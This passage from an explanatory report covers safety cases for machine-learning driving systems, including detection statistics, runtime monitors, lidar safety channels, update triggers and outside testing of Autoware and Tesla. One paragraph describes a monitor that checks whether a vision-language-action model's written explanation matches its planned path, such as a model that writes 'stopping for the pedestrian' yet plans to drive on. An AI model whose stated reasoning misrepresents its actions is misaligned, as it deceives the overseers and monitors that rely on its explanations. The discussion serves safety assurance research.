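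Dividing the target makes each part harder to prove. For the three testable limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with about 98.3% confidence. That takes roughly 82,000 encounters without a late detection, and 205,000 without an error for each of the other two limits. Testing the complete vehicle would take only 30,000 encounters without a failure, but the vehicle would have to be finished and the encounters would have to involve real people. Developers can test detection on recordings without endangering anyone. No planned test can establish the allowance for unlisted situations, though random driving can give a rough estimate of how often new situations occur.

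A car that stopped constantly would also satisfy the claim. The manufacturer therefore needs a second claim, about unnecessary braking, and has to support both with evidence from the same software at the same confidence threshold. This is necessary because a change that helps one claim can weaken the other, as in SMIRK, where the filter that prevented false detections also made the system miss the construction worker.

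### Models without labels

End-to-end driving models do not provide some of the evidence in the table. According to *Argus* (2025), they typically output a short path and a desired speed, so there may be no labels to check against expert rules. Testers can still observe whether the car stops. *Argus* notes that such systems commit violations even in scenarios from their training. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most published work offers better test results rather than formal guarantees.

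Auxiliary outputs, such as boxes and lane lines, restore the evidence about detection, but the safety case must then also show that the planned path depends on them. Alpamayo-1.5, which registered obstacles but often did not brake in time, would have failed that step.

Vision-language-action models take in images and text, and many produce a written explanation as well as a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre in the explanation. It could catch a model that writes "stopping for the pedestrian" and plans to drive on. But if the model fails to detect the pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and plans to drive on, the monitor would miss the error because the explanation and the path agree.

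Some of these models also accept spoken or written instructions, which creates a new hazard. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues wrote two safety case patterns (reusable pieces of argument) for this problem, using SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in the CARLA simulator. One supports the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern splits its claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. Because a car that refused every instruction would be useless, the team also extended the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions and their expected results.

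The patterns are a framework for evidence that developers still have to collect. Their top-level argument includes a claim that SimLingo processes camera images properly, but the two patterns develop only the claims about instructions. Yu and colleagues leave conflicting perception data, uncertainty and ambiguous language to future work. A developer using the patterns to argue that a car stops at crossings would still have to supply most of the argument.

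### Monitors and separate braking channels

Developers can also check the path a driving model plans without explaining how the model works. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that lets the car follow a planned path only if the path passes a safety check. If no path passes, the car brakes. The braking doesn't have to pass the same check, so the safety case needs separate evidence that braking is safe in situations where it could be dangerous, such as when a lorry is close behind.

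A monitor is also limited by the quality of its information. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a monitor switches control to a simple rule-based driver when the model's path conflicts with the navigation command. That driver receives the exact positions of all other vehicles from the simulator. On a real road, it would need its own perception system, which might miss the same pedestrian as the main model.

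Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a separate channel with a different method of detection. An end-to-end model drives, while a conventional lidar program looks for solid objects and brakes if the model has missed one in the car's path. Because the program follows fixed geometric rules, engineers can prove that it detects every object tall enough for its distance:

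y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the object's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the program. With the invented values k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, the program is certain to detect a child one metre tall up to 40 metres away. With the 0.5-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking rate used in earlier examples, a car can stop within that distance from about 69 km/h, so the proof implies that this is the car's maximum speed.

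An earlier version of this system braked for obstacles anywhere in view, including those beside the car's lane. The new version uses the driving model's lane lines to brake only for objects in the car's lane. For objects in neighbouring lanes, it just releases the accelerator. Safety engineers normally forbid a safety channel from using unproven outputs, but Bansal and colleagues prove that it can use such an output without weakening the guarantee if that output and the model's obstacle detection do not depend on each other.

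The guarantee covers failures of obstacle detection while the lane lines are correct. Obstacle detection and the lane lines both rely on the same camera and lidar data, so bad data could make both wrong at once. The risk would then be no higher than without the safety channel, but it may be higher than with the earlier version.

The proof assumes stationary obstacles, which is a more serious gap for the claim about crossings. Suppose a pedestrian in the next lane is one second from stepping in front of a car that is 30 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. The system releases the accelerator but doesn't brake. When the pedestrian enters the car's lane, the car is about 16 metres away and needs 23 metres to stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that crossing road users remain an open problem. A separate lidar channel is still valuable when the camera misses a stationary person, but it cannot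 replace a system that recognises that someone is about to cross.

### What an update changes

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. How much of the earlier evidence they also have to renew depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained video model | Detection, recognition and changed-condition tests, and any simulation that imitates the old model's errors |
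| Compressed network or new computer | The same tests, run on the new hardware |
| New prediction or planning software | Closed-loop tests, including scenes where the car should keep waiting |
| New city or climate | The target, the expert rules, the list of conditions and the test data |

Retraining does not affect the proof that corrected labels obey the rules. Other evidence needs a review that extends beyond the changed component, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

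A company may not know that a model it uses has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products rely on another company's model, which the supplier can update without notice. A vehicle manufacturer should therefore name the exact version in the safety case and not run any other version until it has repeated the tests.

Events on the road can trigger a review too. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the model's performance while it runs and watching for wider changes that make the requirements unsuitable. In their example from medicine, an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard at the design stage, so the team reopened the hazard analysis.

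Developers can set numerical triggers for investigation in advance. If the safety case assumes one late detection per 10,000 encounters and the fleet has 100,000 encounters a week, the operator should expect about ten late detections a week. If late detections are independent, chance alone would produce 18 or more in only about one week in 70, so 18 would be a reasonable trigger. A single event should also trigger an investigation if it contradicts an assumption, such as when both the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian in clear weather.

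### Does a safety case make anyone safer?

Critics object that a team asked to show that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, and that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the fire hazard.

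The published work on machine learning partly supports the critics. SMIRK's case has all the documents that AMLAS requires, and reviewers formally inspected its requirements, but a looser limit was used to count one requirement as met. The AMLAS example contains an inference in the wrong direction. A well-organised tree did not prevent either mistake, and it may have made them harder to notice because every box was filled.

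Defenders can point to the same examples, because outsiders can find the mistake in SMIRK only because Borg and colleagues published the requirement, the limit and the result. A company that reported just a mAP or a crash rate would give readers nothing comparable to check. But this defence depends on companies being open, and they have reasons not to be. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability. The team removed most of the information about who had contributed what, and accepts that this weakened the work.

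A newer method, Assurance 2.0, is designed to counter confirmation bias. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies it to end-to-end driving. Developers must record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. If the claim is that lidar detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera misses, one defeater is that heavy rain affects both sensors. The team must answer it with evidence, narrow the claim or leave the objection open for assessors to see. This is an improvement, but developers can only record the defeaters they think of.

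Independent assessors are more likely to notice what a safety case has left out, since they have no stake in the outcome. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited companies check that each case is complete and its evidence authentic, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that others can trace changes. The UN rules also give auditors and approval authorities a role. Assessors who only read documents may still miss a hazard that nobody wrote down, which is a good reason to test the vehicle as well.

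### Tests by outsiders

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested driving systems without access to their internal workings. They simulated 14 basic driving tasks for Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, and ran each test case three times. The system failed a task if there was a collision in any run, and it passed six of the 14.

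Autoware had no collisions in 50 cases with a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it collided in 79% of cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A safety case could have correctly cited the first result to support the claim "the vehicle will stop for a pedestrian at a crossing", even though the vehicle was dangerous to anyone crossing a few metres away. Assessors therefore need to examine which claims a manufacturer has chosen to make, as well as whether it has proved them.

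The researchers also had Autoware drive about 3,500 simulated laps among other vehicles. They estimated that it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps revealed faults nobody had set out to test. In one roundabout, Autoware stopped and stayed stuck after another car entered slightly too far. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

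For a video model, the main limitation is that Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all road users. The 50 cases without a collision are therefore evidence about its planning, but not about whether it would have detected the pedestrian with its cameras.

Their track tests of a Tesla did include perception. The car, running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, stopped or gave way in all ten tests, five with a vehicle turning left across its path and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The tests show that outsiders can assess a commercial car without the manufacturer's help. But if the five dummy tests were a random sample, a car that failed in 45% of such encounters would still have a 5% chance of passing them all.

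Outside testers could learn more from a few track tests if they chose tests that check the assumptions in the safety case. If a manufacturer assumes that clothing makes no difference, testers could dress the dummy in reflective strips, which caused two of the three cars to fail in Kidd and Spivey's experiment. One failure would disprove an assumption that thousands of ordinary encounters might never test.
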